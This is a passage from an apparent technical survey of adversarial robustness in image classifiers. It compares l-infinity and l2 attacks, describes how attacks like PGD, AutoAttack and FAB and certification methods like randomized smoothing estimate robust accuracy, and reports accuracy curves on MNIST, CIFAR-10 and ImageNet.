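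But the attacks in these experiments were very small. The comparison of training methods used an l-infinity budget of 0.005, about a sixth of 8/255, and the study of image size used 0.0008, which is less than the smallest change in brightness the image can record. A linear approximation is most accurate for such small changes.

At larger budgets, a single factor k is hard to reconcile with the reversal that Araujo and colleagues measured between their two adversarially trained models. Their l2 budget was about 26 times their l-infinity budget. If both models were linear, k would have to be below 26 for the model trained on l-infinity perturbations and above 26 for the one trained on l2 perturbations.

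The type of attack used in training plausibly explains a difference in that direction. For logistic regression, Galloway and colleagues showed that an l-infinity attack during training lowers the correct class's score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, and an l2 attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore penalises the l1 norm of the weights, which tends to concentrate them on fewer inputs and so reduce k.

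### Random noise and the worst direction

The linear model also explains why random noise does so little harm. Moving an image a distance r in a random direction typically changes the score by about r‖w‖₂/√d, because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly at right angles to w. Moving it the same distance in the best direction changes the score by r‖w‖₂. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the best l2 perturbation to change the score equally. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proved this gap for linear classifiers.

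The corresponding gap for l-infinity is smaller. If every value moves by ε with a random sign, the score typically changes by ε‖w‖₂, compared with ε‖w‖₁ for the best choice of signs. The gap is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the factor k again. For the linear classifier with 300 large weights, three changes of the same l2 length, 1.74, have very different effects:

| Change of length 1.74 | Movement in the score |
|---|---|
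| Every value moves 8/255 with a random sign | about 0.5 |
| Every value moves 8/255 with the best sign | 13.8 |
| Every value moves in proportion to its weight | 30.5 |

An l-infinity attack is much closer to the best direction than noise is, but it has less than half the effect that a perturbation of the same l2 length would have in that direction.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the l2 result to networks and to cases between noise and a full attack. It considers an attacker who picks the best perturbation within a subspace spanned by m random directions. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, that perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Pure noise corresponds to m = 1 and an unrestricted attack to m = d. An attacker who searches 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only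 about ten times as long as the smallest one, and this longer perturbation may still be hard to see.

For networks, the proof requires the boundaries between classes to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of a boundary and touches it at a given point. When m is large, the radius of that ball must be at least about 5d/m times the minimal distance. If the search covers 1% of the dimensions (m = d/100), the radius must be at least about 500 times the minimal distance.

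Computing this curvature for a real network is difficult, so they tested the prediction on four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. They searched for perturbations in random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. In every case, the average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. Individual results varied most on MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked almost flat, except where the regions of three classes met. This is good evidence that undefended networks behave nearly linearly at the distances that matter for l2 attacks, but they didn't test l-infinity attacks or adversarially trained models.

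### Attacks on part of the input

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, made a similar comparison for both norms. They let the attacker change only m of the d input values, chosen at random for each image, and measured how often the attack succeeded at each budget. For both norms, success depended on m and ε only through a single number:

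ε · m/d for l-infinity

ε · √(m/d) for l2

If the attacker can change only a tenth of the values, an l-infinity budget must be ten times as large to succeed equally often, but an l2 budget only about 3.2 times as large. The linear model gives exactly this result, because a random tenth of the weights has about a tenth of the l1 norm but about 0.32 (the square root of a tenth) of the l2 norm. An l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker loses the contribution of any pixel they cannot change, whereas an l2 budget limits the total length of the change, so the attacker can use the leftover length to change the remaining pixels more.

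Godfrey and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and two residual networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. For each network, they plotted attack success against the budget for many values of m. The curves nearly coincided when they rescaled the budget by the formula. Success fell substantially only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input values. The formula worked less well for l1 attacks.

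They took the agreement as evidence that adversarial examples come from the locally linear behaviour of networks with many inputs. It does support that view, especially since one simple model predicts a different power for each norm. But the test only compares curves for the same norm, so the results would look the same even if a network's l2 and l-infinity curves had different shapes. They also chose the pixels at random, and an attacker who picked the most influential tenth would need a smaller budget than the formula gives.

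### Limits of the linear account

When the decision boundary is curved, a single factor cannot convert the whole l-infinity accuracy curve into the l2 curve, because the factor can vary between images. Suppose one image has an l-infinity distance of 0.01 to the boundary and a local factor of 40, while another has a distance of 0.02 and a local factor of 10. Their l2 distances are then 0.4 and 0.2, so the image that fails first as the l-infinity budget grows fails second under l2. Stretching the axis cannot reverse the order in which images fail, so the two curves generally have different shapes.

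Curvature may also affect the two norms unequally. In the example with 300 large weights, the l-infinity perturbation is more than twice as long as the l2 perturbation that does the same damage. The l-infinity prediction therefore holds only if the gradient at the original image stays accurate over a longer distance.

With more than two classes, the nearest wrong class in l-infinity may not be the nearest in l2, even if every boundary is flat. A linear classifier with ten classes has a separate boundary between the correct class and each of the nine others, and each boundary has its own weights and its own k. The theorem of Risse and colleagues applies only to two classes.

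Their proof also leaves out the limits on pixel values, which stop an attacker from darkening a black pixel or brightening a white one. This matters most for MNIST's nearly black-and-white images. Suppose these limits block the change that would help the attack for a random half of the pixels, and the attack does not push the others to their limits. The l1 norm of the usable weights is then half the original, which doubles the l-infinity distance. The l2 norm falls only by a factor of √2, so the l2 distance rises by about 41%. The conversion factor drops from k to about 0.71k. This correction varies between images because different pixels are blocked.

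Where the theorem does hold, it applies to one model at a time. Two linear classifiers usually have different values of k, so a change of norm stretches their curves by different amounts and can alter how they compare. Risse and colleagues constructed a pair of linear classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. One is never less robust than the other in l-infinity, but their l2 curves cross. A numerical case with two test inputs shows how this happens:

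| | Classifier A, k = 20 | Classifier B, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity distances | 0.02 and 0.06 | 0.015 and 0.03 |
| l2 distances | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.45 and 0.9 |

Classifier A is at least as accurate as B at every l-infinity budget, but at an l2 budget of 0.42, B still labels both inputs correctly while A labels only one correctly. At an l2 budget of 1.0, A labels one input correctly and B labels neither correctly.

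## How attacks and proofs estimate the curve

Exact methods can compute the minimal adversarial distance r(x) for small networks, but they are too slow for the large networks in common use. Researchers therefore approach r(x) from both sides. An attack that finds a working perturbation of size a(x) establishes that r(x) is at most a(x). A proof that no perturbation of size c(x) or less can work establishes that r(x) is greater than c(x). Counting test images then limits robust accuracy at any budget ε:

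(share of images with c(x) ≥ ε) ≤ ρ(ε) ≤ (share of images with a(x) > ε)

Both limits can be loose. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that proofs are much harder to carry out than attacks, while an attack that often fails gives an upper limit too high to be useful.

### Fixed-budget attacks

A fixed-budget attack looks for the change within a given budget that raises the loss the most. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing. It works as follows:

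1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values.
3. Take a step of size η. In l-infinity, every value moves by η, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g. In l2, the whole image moves by η · g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region. In l-infinity, this means cutting off any change larger than ε. In l2, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε if it is longer. Values below 0 or above 1 return to the nearest limit.
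5. Repeat from step 2, and count the image as lost if the classifier gives a wrong label.

The two moves in step 3 are based on the best perturbations of a linear classifier. PGD in effect treats the network as linear for one short step, then recomputes the gradient.

An attack's step size matters a great deal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried a range of sizes and chose ε/10 for l-infinity and ε/4 for l2. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these steps are 0.8/255 per input value in l-infinity and 0.125 in length in l2.

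One run of PGD at a fixed budget gives one point on the accuracy curve, because it shows only whether each image is still classified correctly at that budget. A curve with ten points takes ten runs, although later runs can skip images already misclassified at a smaller budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Ten halvings locate that budget to within about a thousandth of the starting range.

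### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of the loss it maximizes. A network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this problem without changing any predicted label.

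In gradient masking, gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial perturbations exist. Croce and Hein found an extreme example in a CIFAR-10 network proposed as a defence. Under l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the network kept 90.2% accuracy against PGD. Dividing the logits by a million reduced that to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. An attack that does not depend on the scale of the logits reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

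AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that tries to avoid such failures without any tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it around a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first step is 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far. It also has a second loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and its closest rival by the gap between the first- and third-ranked classes:

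DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. A constant that multiplies every logit cancels out.

Two of the four attacks use self-adjusting PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a version of the DLR loss aimed at each of nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, follows the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

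On 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average accuracy under self-adjusting PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%. The best ordinary PGD reached 50.5% with the DLR loss, so changing the step rule mattered less. For models trained in l2, the choice of loss made little difference. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published defences, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in eight.

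### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel an image and returns its size. One run over the test set gives a distance for every image, and sorting those distances gives the whole curve. The search is difficult because it has to produce a wrong label while keeping the perturbation small.

Carlini and Wagner combined the goals in one sum. For a chosen wrong class t, their l2 attack minimises

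‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of t, or zero once t is in the lead. If the constant c is too small, the label never changes. If it is too large, the search rushes across the boundary and ends with a longer perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore runs again and again with different values of c. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values for each image, with 10,000 steps for each value. To keep pixels within range, they wrote each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

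This method does not carry over directly to l-infinity. Gradient descent on the l-infinity norm reduces only the largest change, even when another is almost as large. The second change then grows until it is the largest, and the search alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

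Later attacks removed the constant c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's length ε after each step. DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the network and by 1 + γ if it doesn't. It then takes a gradient step and rescales the perturbation to length ε. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the length by 1 − γ², a slight decrease that makes the search finer. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and found slightly worse perturbations.

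DDN works only in l2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms, including l-infinity. Their attack, FMN, projects a perturbation that is too large but does not stretch one that is smaller than the current limit. Until it first succeeds, it sets the limit to

ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q

where L is the correct class's lead over its closest rival and the lq norm is the dual of lp. The second term is the distance to a flat boundary, the same formula as for a linear classifier. Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it raises and lowers the limit by ever smaller fractions.

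FAB uses the flat-boundary formula at every step. From the current point, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and picks the nearest boundary. It then finds the point on that estimated boundary closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image, keeping all pixels within range. The next point is a weighted average of the two, moved slightly further so that it is more likely to cross the real boundary. Including the second point in the average keeps the search from drifting away from the original image. If the new point fools the network, FAB moves it 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it.

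Minimum-norm attacks estimate an accuracy curve faster than fixed-budget attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 random starts took 31,900 seconds to measure accuracy at five budgets. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, took 12,093 seconds with 100 starts to measure accuracy at every budget.

### Signs of a weak attack

A weak attack can overestimate robust accuracy by a very large margin. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a CIFAR-10 defence that had reported 48.4% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. The defence itself stayed the same throughout:

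| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Attack that starts from a distant error and follows the boundary | 5% |
| The same, repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

A few simple checks catch many such failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs, and *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) tests for all five in a model that has 43.65% accuracy under 20-step PGD with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

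| Warning sign | Result for the 2024 model |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | 76.31% accuracy after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Attacks without access to the model do more damage than attacks with it | 59.17% without access, 43.65% with it |
| A larger budget does not do more damage | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| An unlimited budget leaves some images standing | 0% at 255/255 |
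| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | None found in 100 samples per surviving image |

The model passed every check, but the 43.65% figure may still be wrong. The first four checks compare the attack with weaker attacks or with itself at other budgets, so an attack that is moderately too weak at every budget can pass them all. Random sampling is a weak check when inputs have thousands of values, because random noise usually has to be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. *Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends 100,000 or more samples, at least a thousand times as many as the 2024 test used.

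No classifier can have robust accuracy above guessing at an l-infinity budget of 0.5. In l2, Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9, which rules out a median minimal adversarial distance of 9 or more. They also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

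Attacks that use no gradients give a more independent test. They use less information than gradient attacks, so they should almost never succeed where gradient attacks fail. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack that does not rely on gradient descent and needs no step size. On some networks it found much lower robust accuracy than PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, and on others about the same.

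### How "Adversarial Frontiers" measures attack strength

These checks can expose a bad attack, but they do not measure how far a reasonable attack is from the best available. Scionis and colleagues tried to measure this gap in 2026 on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. Six of the attacks work in l2 and three in l-infinity. Each attack ran for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They repeated the runs with separate searches towards the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, with five random starting points.

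For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool had found. These distances give the lowest curve the pool can produce, which they call the attack frontier. To score a single attack, they used an index from *AttackBench* (2024), a framework that compares attacks at equal numbers of queries. It starts from the area under the curve that attack a produces:

A(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_min

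where ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The index is then

AOI(a) = [ρ(0) · ε_min − A(a)] / [ρ(0) · ε_min − A(frontier)]

If the attack never succeeded, the remaining area would be ρ(0) · ε_min, so the attack would score 0%. An attack that matches the frontier at every budget scores 100%.

An attack with an index above 90% can still give a large error in robust accuracy at a particular budget. Take the ten images from earlier, whose l2 distances range from 0 to 1.8. Clean accuracy is 90% and ε_min is 1.8, so the full rectangle has area 1.62. The area under the true curve is the average distance, 0.72. Suppose an attack finds perturbations that are all 10% too long. The area under its curve up to 1.8 is 0.774, so its index is (1.62 − 0.774)/(1.62 − 0.72) = 94%. At a budget of 0.95, however, its estimate of robust accuracy is 40%,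 when the true figure is 30%.

Scionis and colleagues then built combinations of attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They added queries wherever doing so raised the average index most per query, using 17 of the models and keeping the other 13 for testing. The average index on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the combinations were not merely fitted to the first 17 models.

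### The error depends on the norm

At the customary budgets, the comparison with AutoAttack on the 13 test models came out differently in the two norms:

| 12,000-query combination against AutoAttack | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in measured robust accuracy | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Models on which it was at least as strong | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average index of AutoAttack | 97.1% | 99.2% |
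| Average index of the combination | 99.6% | 99.6% |

With 1,000 images per model, 0.2 points is two images, so the two methods practically agree in l-infinity. In l2, AutoAttack's accuracy figures were too high by at least 1.5 points on average, and the error varied between models. One ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, and two others fell by about four points each. These three models account for nearly two thirds of the total difference.

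The norm used in training also matters. For the four CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained only in l2, the combination and AutoAttack gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other at the l2 budget. All the large l2 corrections were for models trained in l-infinity. Comparisons in l2 that rely on AutoAttack therefore slightly favour models trained in l-infinity over those trained in l2.

Extra computation probably explains only part of the l2 gap. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so its average number of queries in l2 ranged from 372 to 7,006 across the test models. But the 4,000-query combination was already at least as strong on all 13 models, including several on which AutoAttack used more than 6,000 queries.

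Earlier comparisons also found larger errors in l2. Croce and Hein ran several attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. PGD's estimates of robust accuracy averaged 1.85 points above the best attack's in l-infinity and 9.51 in l2. An MNIST model whose gradients are misleading for PGD in l2 inflates the second average. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was within 0.04 points of the best attack in both norms, so robust accuracy is not always harder to measure in l2.

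Carlini and Wagner's results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network show a similar pattern. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated boundary and stops at the first error, needed an average l2 length of 0.85, while their own attack needed 0.17. A curve measured with DeepFool would therefore have made the network look about five times as robust in l2. In l-infinity, a simple repeated sign step did better than their more elaborate attack, needing 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

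Scionis and colleagues suggest that l-infinity attacks are close to their limit because the field has concentrated on that norm. Their index is not enough to confirm this, since it compares attacks only with the best of the pool, and the true curve may be lower. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it is unreliable for models with gradient masking. Scionis and colleagues also propose rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This shortcut needs the same caution because, although more queries can only lower the new model's curve, a better attack could also lower the established model's curve.

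### Proofs from limits on sensitivity

A proof has to rule out every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. One way is to limit how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Khan and colleagues apply this to a network that converts an image into a list of features, followed by a simple classifier. If the classifier's answer stays the same when the features move by up to ε, it also stays the same when the image changes by up to ε/L. With ε = 1 and L = 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.25.

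The guarantee is only as good as the value of L it uses. Khan and colleagues encourage a small L by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network when its features change too much. Because random samples can miss the worst direction, the researchers describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

The l-infinity distance nets mentioned earlier have a built-in limit on how much their scores can change. Each unit computes the l-infinity distance between its inputs and its stored weights. If no input moves by more than ε, that distance cannot change by more than ε, and the same holds through every layer. Each final score therefore moves by at most ε, so the predicted label cannot change if the leading score is more than 2ε ahead. At 8/255, this requires a lead of about 0.063. In 2021 these networks had a certified accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, meaning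 that they classified this share of test images correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget could change the label.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can be applied to any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, asks the original classifier for a label, and returns the label that is most likely over all such noisy copies. If the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

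R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. In practice p_B is usually set to 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and 84.1% of noisy copies receive the top label, then Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and R = 0.5, the customary CIFAR-10 budget. If 99% do, R is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with p_A, which has a flat boundary. The noise cloud around the image lies mostly on the correct side, and its centre is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the boundary. Moving the image σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) straight towards the boundary puts it there, and the top label loses its majority. For any other classifier with the same p_A, the same move leaves the top label at least as probable under the noise.

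No one can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it from many noisy copies of the image and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if the network gives all of 100,000 copies the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A large radius therefore needs strong noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the 2019 paper certified 49% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0, the customary budget, with σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 also lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the share certified at 0.5 to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying.

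These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so they do not give a lower limit on the original network's curve.

### Why the l-infinity guarantee is small

Converting an l2 guarantee to l-infinity divides the radius by √d. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 becomes 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. On ImageNet, the same radius becomes 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest change an image file can record. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to 99.975% of noisy copies.

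Three papers from 2020 found strong limits on how far a different kind of noise could avoid this loss. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each input value, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, up to a constant. This is the same rate as for Gaussian noise. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues reached the same rate for any method that uses only the frequencies of labels under noise.

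Blum, Dick and colleagues show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that protecting every possible classifier at an l-infinity budget of ε requires noise whose standard deviation in almost every pixel is proportional to at least ε√d. A classifier that adds up all d pixels illustrates why. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the sum by dε, but independent noise of standard deviation σ changes the sum by only about σ√d, because most of it cancels out. The noise can therefore hide the attack only if σ is comparable to ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, which is more than the whole brightness range.

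These results apply only to methods that treat the network as a black box, whose proofs must therefore hold for the worst classifier that could have produced the same votes. The l-infinity distance nets avoid the limit because their proof uses the structure of the network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy of 40.06% is well below the 67.9% that the strongest model in the study by Scionis and colleagues kept under attack. Since the two figures come from different models, the gap combines the accuracy lost by building a network that allows a proof with any adversarial examples the attacks missed.

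## Accuracy curves of undefended classifiers

Classifiers with ordinary training lose nearly all their accuracy at perturbations well below the usual budgets. The most complete paired figures come from Croce and Hein, who in 2020 ran their FAB attack and several other attacks on ordinary networks for three datasets. The tables below give the lowest accuracy any of these attacks produced at each budget. Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images for l-infinity and l1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 500 for l2.

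### MNIST

The MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and a clean accuracy of 98.7%.

| l-infinity budget | Accuracy | l2 budget | Accuracy | l1 budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91.9% | 0.5 | 92.6% | 2 | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 74.6% | 1.0 | 46.2% | 4 | 75.2% |
| 0.07 | 40.4% | 1.5 | 7.0% | 6 | 43.3% |
| 0.09 | 12.8% | 2.0 | 0.2% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 0.11 | 2.4% | 2.5 | 0.0% | 10 | 8.4% |

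Budgets in the same row are not equivalent. Accuracy is almost zero at an l-infinity budget of about 0.1, so it can barely fall further at the usual budget of 0.3.

The l-infinity curve is S-shaped because few digits lie very close to a decision boundary or far from one. About 62% have a minimal adversarial distance between 0.05 and 0.09, so accuracy falls fastest in that range. For each additional 0.01 of budget, it falls by about 2 points up to 0.03, 17 points between 0.05 and 0.07, and 5 points between 0.09 and 0.11.

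Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured median distances for another ordinary network, with 99.1% clean accuracy. They ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. The median size was 0.08 in l-infinity and 1.1 in l2. Each of these budgets leaves the network with 50% accuracy, and the l2 budget is about 14 times the l-infinity budget. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.08 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.08 × √784 = 2.24, so the median l2 perturbation is about half that long.

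A ratio of 14 fits the linear account but is weak evidence for it, because geometry alone forces the ratio to lie between 1 and 28 for any classifier. Several linear models would give a ratio near 14. One relies equally on about 200 of the 784 pixels. Another has normally distributed weights on all the pixels, which would give a ratio of 22, but the attack cannot move a random half of the pixels in the direction that would help because they are already black or white. This lowers the ratio to 16. These two models cannot be distinguished using the medians.

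### CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network has eight convolutional and two fully connected layers and a clean accuracy of 89.2%.

| l-infinity budget | Accuracy | l2 budget | Accuracy | l1 budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 55.6% | 0.1 | 67.6% | 2 | 50.8% |
| 1.5/255 | 37.4% | 0.15 | 53.8% | 4 | 22.4% |
| 2/255 | 21.2% | 0.2 | 41.8% | 6 | 8.1% |
| 2.5/255 | 11.8% | 0.3 | 20.6% | 8 | 2.5% |
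| 3/255 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 8.0% | 10 | 0.7% |

Accuracy on this l-infinity curve starts falling immediately. It drops 34 points by a perturbation size of 1/255, the smallest change an image file can record, so many photographs must lie very close to a decision boundary.

Other ordinary networks lose accuracy at least as fast. Risse and colleagues tested a smaller one that had 40% accuracy at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 56-layer residual network with 92.6% clean accuracy. The median l-infinity perturbation needed to make it misclassify an image was 0.002, about half a recordable step, compared with about 0.0045 for Croce and Hein's less accurate network.

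These curves assume an attacker who knows the network or can at least query it. One of Dong and colleagues' attacks used only the network's output probabilities and also reached a median of 0.002. But perturbations made on a different, adversarially trained network were much less effective. The best of these had a median of 0.049, and the network kept at least 70% accuracy against them at 8/255.

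The lower end of a curve is especially sensitive to the choice of attack. At 3/255, Croce and Hein's best attack left 5.4% accuracy, DeepFool left 19.0%, and the Distributionally Adversarial Attack left 54.4% even with 50 restarts. Accuracy under this last attack fell only ten percentage points between 1/255 and 3/255, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the network fairly robust.

### ImageNet

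For larger images, Croce and Hein used Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader classes than ImageNet, and an ordinary 50-layer residual network. They tested 500 images for each norm.

| l-infinity budget | Accuracy | l2 budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 74.6% | 0.2 | 76.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 37.8% | 0.4 | 40.6% |
| 0.75/255 | 12.2% | 0.6 | 14.8% |
| 1/255 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 4.0% |
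| 1.25/255 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

Nearly the whole l-infinity curve covers perturbations smaller than one step in an 8-bit pixel value. An attacker who must save the altered image as an 8-bit file cannot use changes this small, but one who feeds numbers directly to the network can.

Rounding to 8 bits affects older ImageNet figures. Carlini and Wagner rounded their perturbed images before measuring them. On an undefended Inception v3 network, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, their average distances to an error were 0.32 in l2 and 0.004 in l-infinity. The l-infinity figure is 1/255, the smallest nonzero value possible after rounding, and two other l-infinity attacks gave the same result. Rounding therefore distorts the ratio of 80 between the l2 and l-infinity figures. It also restricts the l2 attack, because a change of length 0.32 can move at most about 6,700 of the image's 268,203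 values by one step.

### The ratio along the curve

A stronger test of the linear account is whether one ratio converts the whole l-infinity curve into the l2 curve. Straight-line interpolation between the measured points in Croce and Hein's tables gives these estimates:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median l-infinity distance | 0.064 | 0.0045 | 0.0016 |
| Median l2 distance | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
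| Ratio at 50% accuracy | 15 | 37 | 212 |
| Ratio at lower accuracies | 15 | 37–38 | 204–212 |
| √d | 28 | 55 | 388 |
| Ratio at 50% as a share of √d | 53% | 66% | 55% |

The ratio stays nearly constant as accuracy falls. On Restricted ImageNet, it changes by about 4% between 50% and 1% accuracy. The estimates are less certain at higher accuracies, because small errors in accuracy shift the budgets more. On MNIST, for example, the ratio at 93% accuracy is between 17 and 19.

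The ratio also grows with image size, much as the linear account predicts. From MNIST to Restricted ImageNet, √d rises 13.9-fold and the ratio rises about 14-fold. The close agreement is partly luck, since the networks and tasks differ and CIFAR-10 does not fit as well.

Weak l2 attacks can hide this regularity. If the CIFAR-10 curves came from PGD alone, the l2 accuracy at a budget of 0.4 would be 15.4% instead of 8.0%, and the ratio there would appear to be 42 instead of 37. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the two curves had different shapes.

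For these networks, an l2 attack lowers accuracy as much as an l-infinity attack when its budget is between half and two thirds of the full length of the l-infinity budget. Setting the l2 budget to the full length therefore makes it much too large. Matching the two budgets by volume sets the l2 budget to 48% of the full length, which is too small by about a tenth on MNIST and a quarter on CIFAR-10.

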